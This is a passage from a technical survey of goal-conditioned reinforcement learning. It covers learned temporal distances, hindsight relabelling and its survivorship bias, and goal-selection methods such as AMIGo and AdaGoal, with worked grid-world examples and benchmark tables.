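Recent data is hard to collect on a robot. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, generated it in a learned world model instead. Their agent, LEXA, used one policy to look for unfamiliar situations and another, the achiever, to reach goals. The achiever practised in episodes simulated by the world model, so the agent could record its current behaviour without moving.

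The distance network takes two states that are k steps apart in an imagined episode and predicts k/H, where H is the length of the episode. With H = 20, for example, two states 5 steps apart have a target of 0.25. The reward is again the negative distance. To cover goals more than one episode away, LEXA also pairs states with images from other episodes and sets their target to 1, the maximum. Some of these labels must be wrong, since separate episodes can pass through neighbouring states. But the agent learned more slowly without them. Goals 2H and 10H steps away both have a distance of about 1, so progress towards either hardly changes the reward.

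Mendonca and colleagues compared this distance with the cosine distance, which measures the angle between the feature lists of two images. They tested the agents on goal images without any further training. The percentages below are average success rates, and the last column gives results for their own version of dynamical distance learning.

| Task | LEXA, temporal | LEXA, cosine | Dynamical distances |
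|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects | 37.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Blocks and bins | 69.4 | 45.8 | 35.4 |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 31.4 | 56.1 | 22.5 |
| Poses of a two-legged walker | 36.7 | 73.1 | 40.0 |

In the kitchen, a robot arm takes up much of the image and can change position within a few steps. The cosine distance therefore rewards the agent heavily for putting the arm in the right place, even if the kettle never moves. A distance measured in steps gives little weight to the arm's position and a lot to the kettle's. When the goal is a body pose, the robot has only itself to move, so similar images are usually close in time, and the agent does better with the cosine distance, which it does not have to learn first. The last column doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure, because those agents also lacked LEXA's separate policy for exploring.

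### A potential that rises by at most one per step

Regression has no data for a goal the agent has never reached, because no recording ends there. In Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation (AIM), Durugkar and colleagues instead considered where the agent spends its time and how far all those places are from the goal.

Let ρ(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later visits counting for less. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least work it takes to turn one into the other, where work means the amount moved times the distance. Here the target distribution has everything at the goal, so there is only one way to do the moving, and the work is

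W = Σ ρ(s)·d(s,g).

W is the average temporal distance to the goal over the states the agent visits. An agent that minimises W spends as little time as possible far from the goal. But the formula for W contains the distance d, which the agent does not know.

The *dual form* replaces d with a potential f(s). We require that the size of the change in f over one step, averaged over what may happen, is never more than 1. On the way from s to g, the changes add up to f(g) − f(s), and the agent takes d(s,g) steps on average, so

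f(g) − f(s) ≤ d(s,g).

Averaging over the states the agent visits gives

f(g) − Σ ρ(s)·f(s) ≤ W.

When every action has a certain outcome, each step of a policy that reaches the goal reduces d by exactly 1. Setting f = −d then satisfies the limit and makes the two sides equal. So the agent can find W by making the left-hand side as large as possible within the limit, which it can check one step at a time.

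Suppose an agent in the walled grid spends half its time in the starting cell, 9 steps from the goal, and half in the cell just past the gap, 4 steps from the goal. If f is minus the number of steps left, the left-hand side is (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. If f is minus the grid distance, which also changes by at most 1 per step, the left-hand side is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Maximising the left-hand side therefore favours the number of steps left, which takes account of the wall.

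In practice f is a neural network that also takes the goal as input, and training minimises

−f(g,g) + E[f(s,g)] + λ·E[max(|f(s,g) − f(s′,g)| − 1, 0)²].

The last term penalises any recorded step on which f changes by more than 1. The policy receives the reward f(s′,g) − b, where b is the constant that keeps the agent from hovering next to the goal. The policy is trained to reach states where f is high, but f is trained to be low in the states where the agent spends its time and high at the goal, even if the agent has never been there.

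The penalty is stricter than the theory because it limits the change in every recorded step, while the theory limits only the average change. On the slippery floor, each step succeeds with probability 0.8. A success reduces the distance by 1.25, and a slip leaves it unchanged. The average change is 0.8·1.25 = 1, which the theory allows, but the change of 1.25 in a successful step exceeds the penalty's limit of 1. If the agent enforced that limit exactly, f could rise by only 1 per cell, and the nine-cell route would appear to take 9 steps instead of 11.25.

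### AIM in a grid and on a robot arm

Durugkar and colleagues tested agents in a 10×10 grid with the goal inside a room and the agent outside it, so the agent had to walk round to the doorway. The agent with AIM's reward was reaching the goal after only 100 updates of its action values. An agent with just the 0/1 task reward was not reaching it, and neither were agents with an RND novelty bonus, a distance learned by regression on time gaps, a reward for avoiding surprise, or the negative straight-line distance, even with up to five times as much interaction. The RND agent covered most of the outer area early on, then settled into a fixed pattern when it found no reward. We would expect the regression agent to fail if it never reached the goal, because it would have no time gap to learn from.

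AIM also worked in a grid where wind pushed the agent downwards in six of the ten columns, and in a grid whose opposite edges were connected. In the connected grid, the reward changed smoothly across the edges. A version that limited how fast f could change with the coordinates, instead of with each step, gave rewards as if the edges were far apart.

A harder test used a simulated Fetch robot arm with four tasks: moving the gripper to a point (Reach), pushing an object to a target (Push), lifting it to a target (Pick and Place), and striking a puck so that it slides to a target out of reach (Slide). All agents used hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as if it were the goal. Over six random seeds, AIM's reward sped up learning on the first three tasks compared with the 0/1 task reward, even when the agent never received the task reward. On Slide, the learning curves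 were similar. The outcome of that task depends on the moment the arm strikes the puck, and Durugkar and colleagues suggest that denser rewards afterwards don't make it easier to connect the result with the strike.

The AIM paper compares the odds of success late in training, measured over 100 episodes per seed. AIM raised the odds on all four tasks relative to the 0/1 reward, by a factor of about 1.8 on Slide and 24 to 130 on the others. The paper also compares AIM with the negative true distance to the target, which is close to an ideal reward in this open workspace. The main text reports similar odds on three of the four tasks. However, the detailed results show that AIM without the task reward had significantly lower odds on both Reach and Pick and Place, so it was statistically indistinguishable from the true-distance reward on only two tasks.

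The other intrinsic rewards were less reliable. The RND bonus gave the agent a faster start on Push but made it worse at Pick and Place, and the regression distance did roughly the reverse. Both kept the agent from learning Slide, and neither worked without the task reward.

### Recognising which states follow which

*Contrastive learning* replaces the prediction of a number with a matching problem. We take N recorded pairs of a state and an action, and for each pair a state that the agent reached K steps later in the same episode. These later states serve as goals. K is random, with probability (1 − γ)γ^k for K = k, so near futures are more common than distant ones. For every goal, a network has to pick out the state and action that preceded it. It gives each combination a score f(s,a,g), and the loss for goal g_i is

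−log[ e^f(s_i,a_i,g_i) / Σ_j e^f(s_j,a_j,g_i) ].

If three candidates have equal scores, the network gives the right one a probability of 1/3, and the loss is 1.10. If the right one scores 2 and the others score 0, the probability is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24.

The best possible score is log p(g|s,a) plus a term that depends only on the goal, where p(g|s,a) is the chance of finding the agent in g after K steps. This probability also depends on how long the agent stays at the goal, so it doesn't yet measure distance. For example, suppose goals A and B are each exactly 3 steps away and γ = 0.9. If the agent stays at A forever after reaching it, the chance of finding it there is 0.9³ = 0.729. If it passes through B only once, the chance of finding it there is 0.1·0.729 = 0.0729.

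*Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) removes this effect by comparing the probability with that of an agent that starts at the goal. The *successor distance* from x to y is

d(x,y) = log[ p(y|y) / p(y|x) ].

For A, p(y|y) is 1, and for B it is 0.1. Both distances are therefore log(1/0.729) = 0.316. One certain step adds log(1/0.9) = 0.105 to the distance, so 0.316 corresponds to the correct 3 steps.

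If the agent takes a random number of steps T to get from x to y, the ratio p(y|x)/p(y|y) equals E[γ^T], the discounted value from the previous section. The successor distance is minus the logarithm of this ratio, so a higher chance of failure increases the distance. If a route reaches the goal in 5 steps with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends in a pit, the distance is equivalent to 5.1 steps. If the probability of success is only 0.1, the distance is equivalent to 27 steps. Regression on time gaps would give 5 steps in both cases.

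For a fixed policy, the successor distance obeys the triangle inequality, just as average travel times do. If T is the travel time, the expected discount E[γ^T] from x to y is at least the product of the expected discounts from x to w and from w to y. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives d(x,y) ≤ d(x,w) + d(w,y).

The agent can use the successor distance without turning it into a reward for each step. Because this distance already includes the whole future, the policy can choose the action with the smallest distance to the goal. But the estimates describe the behaviour in the recordings, so if the recordings contain only detours, the estimates reflect those detours.

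### Joining routes from different recordings

Suppose one recording from the walled grid goes from the start to the cell just past the gap in 5 steps, and another goes from that cell to the goal in 4. No recording covers the whole route, so contrastive learning has no example in which the goal follows the start. But the triangle inequality implies that the goal is at most 5 + 4 = 9 steps from the start. Combining parts of different recordings this way is called *stitching*.

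A network can be built so that its distances always obey the triangle inequality. It turns each state into a list of numbers, and the distance from one state to another is the largest amount by which a number in the first state's list exceeds its counterpart in the second's, or 0 if none does. The distance from (3,1) to (1,2) is 2 and the distance back is 1, so the two directions can differ. The triangle inequality holds because, for numbers x, y and z in the same position of three lists, the excess of x over z is at most the excess of x over y plus the excess of y over z. Practical networks average the distances from several such lists.

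*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) introduced Quasimetric RL, which uses networks of this kind to learn the best possible values instead of those of the recorded behaviour. Its objective is guaranteed to recover the best possible values, and the method needed less experience than its alternatives on several benchmarks, with both images and coordinates.

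Random transitions can make the learned distance too short. For example, suppose a teleporter sends the agent to a cell next to the goal with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a cell 20 steps from the goal. When the agent lands next to the goal, its experience records that cell as one step from the teleporter. If a method assumes the agent can choose that step, the triangle inequality puts the goal at most 2 steps from the teleporter. The average number of steps is actually 1 + 0.1·1 + 0.9·20 = 19.1.

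*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) introduced Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), which combines the two approaches. TMD starts from a contrastive estimate, which can span long stretches of a recording without accumulating errors from step to step. Its network obeys the triangle inequality, and training adds two further conditions.

One condition is that choosing an action takes no time, so d(s,(s,a)) = 0. Here (s,a) stands for the agent in state s having chosen action a. Together with the triangle inequality, this gives

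d(s,g) ≤ 0 + d((s,a),g)

for every action a. The distance from a state can therefore be no larger than the distance after its best action, and the agent does not have to search through the actions to establish this.

The other condition handles chance. For each recorded action, TMD requires

e^−d((s,a),g) = γ·E[e^−d(s′,g)],

where the average is over the possible next states. For the teleporter with γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9·(0.1·0.9 + 0.9·0.9²⁰) = 0.179, which corresponds to about 16 steps. That is less than the average of 19.1, because discounting favours gambles, but far from 2. If the recordings cover every state and action, repeatedly imposing all the conditions leads to the distance of the best policy, whichever policy made the recordings.

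The researchers tested TMD on OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn only from existing recordings. The table shows success rates in per cent for some of its data sets. In those marked "stitch", the agent has to combine recordings. GCIVL fits a value function by a form of regression, without a quasimetric network.

| Data set | TMD | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
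| Ant, large maze | 81.5 | 82.7 | 74.6 | 15.7 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 37.3 | 10.8 | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Humanoid, medium maze, stitch | 68.5 | 36.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 6.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Ant, maze with teleporters | 49.6 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 32.0 |
| Point, maze with teleporters, stitch | 29.3 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 44.4 |

When the recordings contain long routes, as in the first row, contrastive learning does as well as TMD. TMD does better when the agent has to stitch routes together or deal with teleporters. It beat both contrastive learning and Quasimetric RL on 13 of the 16 data sets, and had the highest score of all seven methods on 10. But in the point maze with teleporters, even plain imitation of the recordings did slightly better than TMD, at 31.5%, and GCIVL did much better. The giant mazes that required stitching remained almost unsolved.

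In the same point maze, removing either of the extra conditions lowered TMD's performance to about the level of contrastive and Quasimetric RL, and removing the contrastive part lowered it even more. The researchers choose the weight of the extra conditions relative to the contrastive loss for each environment, based on how much stitching and randomness they expect. This is a weakness because it requires some knowledge of the task.

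### Recognising whether the agent has arrived

Contrastive matching can also show whether the agent has reached its goal, without measuring the distance to it. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build the agent DISCERN in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*. DISCERN received a past image as its goal and acted for a fixed number of steps. A second network was then given the final image and had to pick out the goal from among K decoys, which were also images from the agent's past.

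The network turns each image into a list of numbers of length 1, so that the product of two lists, ℓ, measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The probability it assigns to the true goal g is

e^βℓ(g) / (e^βℓ(g) + Σ_k e^βℓ(d_k)),

where d_1 to d_K are the decoys and β = K + 1. With three decoys, a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.1 to each decoy, the probability is 0.89. Training raises this probability, and the agent's reward is max(0, ℓ(g)) after the last step and 0 before it. Warde-Farley and colleagues preferred the similarity to the log-probability as a reward because it does not depend on which decoys the network happened to draw.

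The matching trains the network to focus on what the agent can control. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine among fish. The agent can move the submarine to where it was in the goal image but cannot arrange the fish, so the submarine's position helps identify the goal and the fish's positions help little. DISCERN therefore learned to match the submarine's position and ignore the fish. It reached a large fraction of goals in *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents with rewards based on pixel distance, or on two other learned similarity measures, did not reach goals reliably in either game.

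DISCERN did better than these alternatives on several simulated control tasks, but not all. In a task with a pole balanced on a cart, it learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. In a first-person 3D environment, it learned to match the positions of the wall and horizon in the goal image, but not to go to the place where the image came from. A partial match can be enough because the objective requires only that the final image identify the goal among the decoys.

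This reward also gives the agent no guidance along the way and does not favour speed, since the agent gets the same reward whether it arrives early or at the last moment. LEXA later had higher success rates than those published for DISCERN on all six control tasks compared, for example 83% against 50% for steering a point mass. However, Mendonca and colleagues had to recreate the goals and could not obtain ones similar to the originals.

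### Using time to shape the value estimate

By 2026, some researchers were using temporal distance without rewarding the agent for reducing it. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) trains a network to turn a state and an action into one list of numbers and a goal into another. If the agent reached the goal after τ steps, training pushes the straight-line distance between the lists toward τ·log(1/γ), which is in the same unit as the successor distance. If the agent did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps, or if the goal comes from another recording, training pushes the distance to be at least 1,000 steps. As in LEXA, the labels for goals from other recordings can be wrong.

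Like regression on time gaps, these distances ignore how often an action fails. Bohlinger and Peters describe two actions that reach the goal in exactly 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. Both have the same target distance. The policy therefore does not use the distance. Instead, another part of the network takes the two lists and predicts, for each future step, the chance that the agent has still not arrived. Adding up these chances with discounting gives the expected discounted waiting time, which is the return from a reward of −1 per step with the sign reversed. With γ = 0.999, it is 226 for the reliable action and 587 for the unreliable one. A further part predicts how much time the agent will spend near the goal, because episodes in these tasks continue after it arrives.

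The tests used seven simulated walking and navigation tasks, with 100 million steps of experience per run and four seeds. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which agents with eight-layer networks reached the goal at least once. Survival RL, also from 2026, predicts arrival times but does not tie distances to them.

| Task | ChronoSRL | Survival RL | Contrastive RL | Contrastive RL with action sequences |
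|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, U4 maze | 99 | 85 | 67 | 66 |
| Ant, big maze | 98 | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 99 | 34 | 41 | 70 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 99 | 50 | 39 | 56 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 94 | 94 | 93 | 94 |

These scores can't be compared with TMD's, because ChronoSRL's agents collect their own experience and TMD's learn from fixed recordings. The lead is large in the mazes, but most of it does not come from the distances. Bohlinger and Peters measured how many steps of each 1,000-step episode the agent spent at its goal, averaged over training. In the hardest ant maze, the full method scored 682 and a version without the distance losses scored 647. The scores were 541 and 508 for the humanoid, and 801 and 800 in the U4 maze. These differences are no larger than the spread between seeds. When Bohlinger and Peters shuffled the arrival times among the training examples, so that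 the distances no longer had the right targets, the full method still scored 674 in the hardest ant maze.

The distance losses helped more when Bohlinger and Peters added them to Survival RL, raising the score in the hardest maze from 143 to 335. But on the humanoid task, three of four runs with the added losses failed to learn.

The learned distances tracked travel time. In the hardest maze, their rank correlation with the number of steps the agent still needed was 0.93, although they overestimated that number several-fold. Yet a policy that chose the action with the smallest distance hardly learned at all, with scores of 70 in the two ant mazes and 17 for the humanoid. Minimising the distance directly also failed in the valve experiment of 2019. Bohlinger and Peters did not test a reward that adds up the distances over a whole episode, as those of Hartikainen and colleagues and LEXA do,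 so their result is not evidence against such rewards. TMD's policy also picks the action with the smallest distance, but it uses a successor distance, which takes account of failures, so the result does not count against TMD either.

ChronoSRL trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed with an error of about 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the other three methods. An agent with a conventional hand-designed reward had an error of 0.07 and did not need the built-in trotting rhythm that the other agents relied on.

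ChronoSRL and Survival RL both failed on two tasks in which a robot arm must push an object to a target. They spent fewer than 100 of 1,000 steps at the goal, while the contrastive methods spent several hundred there. The goal was the object's position, which hardly changes until the arm has learned to push the object. In most training examples the object was therefore already at the relabelled goal, and only 3 to 4% contained an arrival time above zero. Bohlinger and Peters suggest including the gripper's position in the goal, because the gripper starts to approach the object long before the object moves.

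## How an agent chooses goals and learns from missed ones

An untrained robot arm that has to push a box to a target will almost never succeed, so a reward for success teaches it almost nothing. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) have the agent learn from a failed attempt by storing it a second time, with the place the box reached as the goal. They compare this to hockey practice, where a player who misses the net on the right still learns how to score in a net further to the right.

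### Relabelling a failed episode

Suppose the agent in the walled grid again starts in column 3, row 1, with its goal in column 4, row 1, but the episode ends after five steps. The agent walks down to row 5 and steps through the gap. These are the first five steps of the shortest route, but the goal is still four steps away. The reward is 0 for a step that ends at the goal and −1 for any other step, so the agent gets −1 five times, just as it would have if it had spent the episode pushing against the wall.

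With hindsight relabelling, the agent stores each transition with the original goal and again with one or more new goals. In the simplest version, the new goal is the final cell of the episode. In another version, called *future*, for each transition the agent draws k new goals from the cells it visited later in the episode. The table shows both versions, with k = 1 and cells written as (column, row).

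| Transition | Reward for original goal (4,1) | Reward for final cell (4,5) | Later cell drawn as goal | Reward for that cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) → (3,2) | −1 | −1 | (3,4) | −1 |
| (3,2) → (3,3) | −1 | −1 | (3,3) | 0 |
| (3,3) → (3,4) | −1 | −1 | (4,5) | −1 |
| (3,4) → (3,5) | −1 | −1 | (3,5) | 0 |
| (3,5) → (4,5) | −1 | 0 | (4,5) | 0 |

Either version adds five entries to the five with the original goal. With k = 4, the future version adds 20. Only the goal and the reward differ between the copies. The state, action and next state stay the same, because the goal affects which action the agent chooses but not what the action does. Kaelbling's 1993 algorithm relied on the same fact. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for a different goal, and a rule for finding a goal that a given state satisfies. For the robot arm, that goal is the current position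 of the box.

The agent learns from the relabelled entries how to get to the far side of the wall. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, some of what it learns carries over to nearby goals, and later attempts may end closer to the original goal. The relabelled goals therefore get harder as the agent improves, without anyone ordering them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with several levels of decisions, calls this an implicit curriculum.

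### Results with and without relabelling

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on rows of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to produce a random target pattern. A standard algorithm could solve the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. They argue that a novelty bonus would not help, because the agent already sees plenty of new patterns, but 40 bits have about a trillion possible patterns, which is too many to explore.

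In the next experiments, a simulated robot arm had to push, slide and lift objects to a target. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of the three tasks. With a count-based novelty bonus instead, it made some progress on sliding only, and with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. For the lifting task, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, because at first no training run succeeded without this help. The future version with k = 4 or 8 worked best and was the only one that nearly always succeeded at sliding. Larger values of k gave worse results because too few of the entries still had the original goal.

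Relabelling also helped when every episode had the same goal, although the arm learned faster when the goals varied.

The arm didn't learn any of the tasks, with or without relabelling, when its reward was based on the straight-line distance between the object and the target. The researchers tried several such rewards, including the negative distance and the progress made in each step. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push tends to move it the wrong way. However, Durugkar and colleagues later had good results on similar tasks with relabelling and the negative distance as the reward, so distance rewards can work on this robot. The particular formulas or training settings may have caused the earlier failure.

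### Lucky outcomes

Relabelling can mislead the agent when the outcome of an action is partly random. Suppose a shortcut leads to the goal with probability 0.25 and into a trap otherwise. In 100 attempts, 25 reach the goal. Relabelling each attempt with its final cell adds 25 more successes for this goal but no failures, because the attempts that ended in the trap now have the trap as their goal. The buffer then contains 50 successes in 125 entries for the original goal, so the shortcut appears to work 40% of the time. The estimate rises further if the agent sometimes reaches this goal by the same shortcut while pursuing other goals.

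Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias. Learning a distance by regression on time gaps has a similar fault.

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) gives an extreme case, adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. In the 5×5 grid, this action would have a 1 in 25 chance of reaching any given goal. But relabelling records each use as a one-step route to wherever the agent landed. Blier and Ollivier prove that relabelling overestimates the action's value, and in their experiments the agent learned to choose it every time. They also prove that ordinary Q-learning with relabelling is unbiased if actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. This helps explain why the method works so well on simulated robot arms.

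*ARCHER* (2018) had instead attributed the bias to relabelling's assumption that the policy would have chosen the same actions for the new goal, and it changed the rewards of relabelled entries to compensate. But this mismatch between actions and goal also exists when outcomes are certain, and Blier and Ollivier proved that relabelling does not bias Q-learning in that case.

Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by weighting the entries. They draw a fraction α of the new goals at random, regardless of what happened in the episode, and the rest by relabelling. If the agent took action a in state s and landed in s′, the weight of the entry is

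W = f(g|s,a) / [α·f(g|s,a) + (1 − α)·f(g|s′)],

where f(g|s,a) is the chance that relabelling will pick g after this action, and f(g|s′) is the same chance once we know where the agent landed. For the shortcut, f(g|s,a) is 0.25, and f(g|s′) is 1 after a success and 0 after a fall into the trap. With α = ½, the unweighted entries show success in ½·0.25 + ½·1 = 62.5% of cases. The weights are 0.4 for a success and 2 for a failure, so the weighted share of successes is 0.625·0.4 = 0.25, which is correct.

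In practice, a neural network estimates the chances f, and large weights make learning unstable. Schramm and colleagues therefore limit the weights, and a range of roughly 0.77 to 1.3 worked best. In our example, these limits would leave the estimate at about 50%, so the agent would still be too optimistic about the shortcut.

Even so, the correction helped when outcomes were uncertain. In a simulated driving task, the agent with ordinary relabelling learned to run a red light, while the agent with the correction learned to wait. A simulated robot that threw a ball, with a 50% chance of wind, hit its target in 75% of throws with the correction and 55% without it. On a real wheeled robot, the corrected policy reached 6 of 10 goals when the short route was blocked, and the uncorrected policy reached 4 of 10. The two methods did equally well when outcomes were certain. The correction takes about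 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and the proof assumes that the agent observes the full state.

### Rules for choosing practice goals

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose which goals the agent would practise. Relabelling doesn't remove the need to choose goals. Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning with AMIGO* that relabelling gives the agent no explicit reason to go beyond the places it can already reach, and keeps rewarding it for reaching easy goals late in training.

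An agent that isn't given goals has to alternate between picking a goal and trying to reach it. The table shows how four rules would divide its attempts among five goals. The rarity rule picks a goal with probability proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of visits to that goal. The intermediate-difficulty rule uses p(1 − p) instead, where p is the recent success rate, and the learning-progress rule uses the size of the change in the success rate.

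| Goal | Visits | Success rate, earlier → recent | Uniform | Rarity | Intermediate difficulty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the start | 100 | 100% → 100% | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Far away, improving | 10 | 20% → 50% | 20% | 8% | 34% | 50% |
| Decided by a coin flip | 20 | 50% → 50% | 20% | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Once mastered, now slipping | 50 | 90% → 60% | 20% | 2% | 32% | 50% |
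| Out of reach, seen once by accident | 1 | 0% → 0% | 20% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

Uniform sampling wastes attempts on goals that are too easy or too hard. The rarity rule is good at pushing the agent outwards, but here the agent spends most of its attempts on a goal it can't reach. Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty avoids both problems but doesn't distinguish goals the agent is learning to reach from goals where success depends on luck. Choosing by learning progress does, and because it counts a falling success rate as well as a rising one, it also sends the agent back to goals it is forgetting. However, the agent needs enough attempts at each goal, or at similar goals, to measure a change.

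The rarity rule uses the same visit counts as a novelty bonus, but only to choose goals. Once the agent has picked a rarely visited cell, its reward depends on whether it reaches that cell or how far away it is. As the cell becomes familiar, the agent picks it less often, but the reward for reaching it doesn't shrink as a novelty bonus would.

Recent methods mostly refine these rules. *TEACH* (2025) orders goals to speed up learning. It also describes another method that chooses goals by how much the agent can expect to explore on the way, and one that infers learning progress from the value function. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses goals the agent sets itself to pre-train policies that adapt to new tasks, and describes repeatedly selecting tasks of intermediate difficulty as an established approach.

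### A teacher that proposes goals

AMIGo, a method by Campero and colleagues, trains a second neural network, the *teacher*, to find goals of intermediate difficulty. The teacher takes the layout of a grid world as input and picks a tile. The *student*, a goal-conditioned policy, then has to change what is on that tile, for instance by moving there, picking up a key or opening a door. If it succeeds after t steps, its reward is 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t_max is the maximum episode length.

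The teacher gets +0.7 if the student takes at least t* steps to reach the goal, and −0.3 if the student reaches it in fewer steps or never reaches it. The threshold t* rises by 1 whenever the student has reached ten goals in a row in more than t* steps each. If t* is 5, the teacher gets −0.3 for a tile two steps away, +0.7 for a tile eight steps away, and −0.3 for a tile in a room the student can't open. In one run, the teacher first picked nearby tiles, then tiles in other rooms, and finally tiles that the student could change only by moving obstacles or handling objects. The student receives no reward along the way, but it has a fair chance of finding the goals as long as they stay just beyond its current ability.

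Campero and colleagues tested AMIGo on six tasks from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with a new layout in every episode. The agent had to find keys, open doors and reach an object to earn an extrinsic reward of at most 1. The table shows the average extrinsic reward at the end of training. RIDE is an exploration bonus for actions that change the agent's learned description of its state.

| Task | AMIGo | RND | RIDE | Visit counts |
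|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, medium | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Key corridor, hard | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Key corridor, harder | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, medium | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Obstructed maze, medium-hard | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, hard | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the three easier tasks, AMIGo did about as well as RND and RIDE. It had a large lead on the three hardest, but its results there varied widely between runs, and it solved the hard obstructed maze in only one of five. AMIGo always saw the whole grid, while the table lists each other method's best result from four combinations of full and partial views. With only full views, RND and visit counts got no reward on any task. Each episode has a new layout, so almost every full view is new and the bonus no longer distinguishes between places.

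The researchers also changed the teacher's reward to see which parts mattered. The next table shows how many steps, in millions, the agent needed on the two easiest tasks and how many of the other four it learned.

| Teacher's reward | Key corridor, medium | Obstructed maze, medium | Harder tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 7 | 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Without extrinsic reward | 240 | 50 | 0 of 4 |
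| Without bonus for tiles that change between episodes | 400 | 37 | 0 of 4 |
| With added novelty bonus for goals | 15 | 20 | 3 of 4 |
| Gaussian reward around t* | 320 | 60 | 0 of 4 |
| Linear rise to t*, then exponential fall | not learned | not learned | 0 of 4 |

An abrupt threshold worked better than a gradual reward, even though a gradual reward reflects how far off the teacher was. Campero and colleagues report that with gradual rewards the teacher often settled on goals that earned it a mediocre reward and didn't help with the task. The formula for the linear version may explain why. With t* = 10, the teacher still earns 0.5 for a goal that the student reaches in five steps and loses nothing for an impossible one, whereas the threshold version penalises both.

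AMIGo provides only limited evidence about learning without an extrinsic reward, as the second and third rows of the table show. In the full version, the teacher also receives the extrinsic reward whenever the student solves the task, and a bonus for picking tiles whose contents differ between episodes, usually doors, keys and other objects. Without either of these, the agent solved none of the harder tasks.

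### A guarantee without extrinsic reward

Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, ask how much experience an agent needs when there is no extrinsic reward. The environment has S states and A actions, and the agent starts in state s₀. It must learn a policy for every goal within distance L, meaning every state that the best policy reaches from s₀ in at most L steps on average. Each learned policy may take at most ε steps longer than the best one. The agent doesn't know which goals are within distance L, so it must also identify them, and its list may include goals up to distance L + ε. The whole result must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

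The agent needs an action that returns it to s₀ from any state. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that without this reset, solving the problem can take exponentially longer, because a wrong move may strand the agent in a state that is very hard to leave.

Their selection rule, AdaGoal, keeps two numbers for each goal. The first, D(g), is an optimistic estimate of the distance from s₀, which with high probability is never above the true distance. The second, E(g), is an upper limit on the error of that estimate. Before each episode, the agent picks

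the goal with the largest E(g), among those with D(g) ≤ L.

For example, let L be 9. A neighbouring cell has D = 1 and E = 0.2, a cell beyond the gap has D = 6 and E = 4, and a cell in a distant room has D = 14 and E = 20. The agent picks the cell beyond the gap, because it has little left to learn from the neighbouring cell and the distant room is too far away even on an optimistic estimate. At the start of training, every goal looks close. The estimated distance to a goal rises as the agent fails to reach it, until the estimate for an unreachable goal exceeds L and the agent stops considering that goal. Training stops when E(g) is at most ε for every remaining goal.

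The number of steps this takes is of the order

Õ(L³SA/ε²), for ε ≤ 1/S.

The product SA is the number of state-action pairs the agent may have to try. Doubling the radius L multiplies the bound by eight, and halving the permitted error ε multiplies it by four. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on δ. A lower bound of L³SA/ε² shows that no method can guarantee a much better result in every environment.

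In the walled grid with L = 9, S = 25, A = 5 (four moves and the reset) and ε = 1/25, the formula gives about 57 million steps before constants and logarithms. An agent in this simple grid would need far fewer, because the bound covers even the worst environment of that size, including ones with random outcomes. The formula is more useful for comparing rules. For uniform sampling, Tarbouriech and colleagues give a bound with S² in place of S, because the agent may waste attempts on nearly every other state. Under the rarity rule, the number of steps needed may grow with the distance to the hardest state, even if that state lies far outside the radius L.

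### Unreachable goals

Tarbouriech and colleagues compared AdaGoal with uniform sampling and the rarity rule in a grid of 52 cells. Four cells were in a second room, which the agent could enter only from the starting cell and only with probability 0.001 per move. Over 1,000 episodes, AdaGoal learned to avoid choosing goals in this room and chose mainly the farthest cells of the first room. Uniform sampling and the rarity rule kept choosing goals in the second room.

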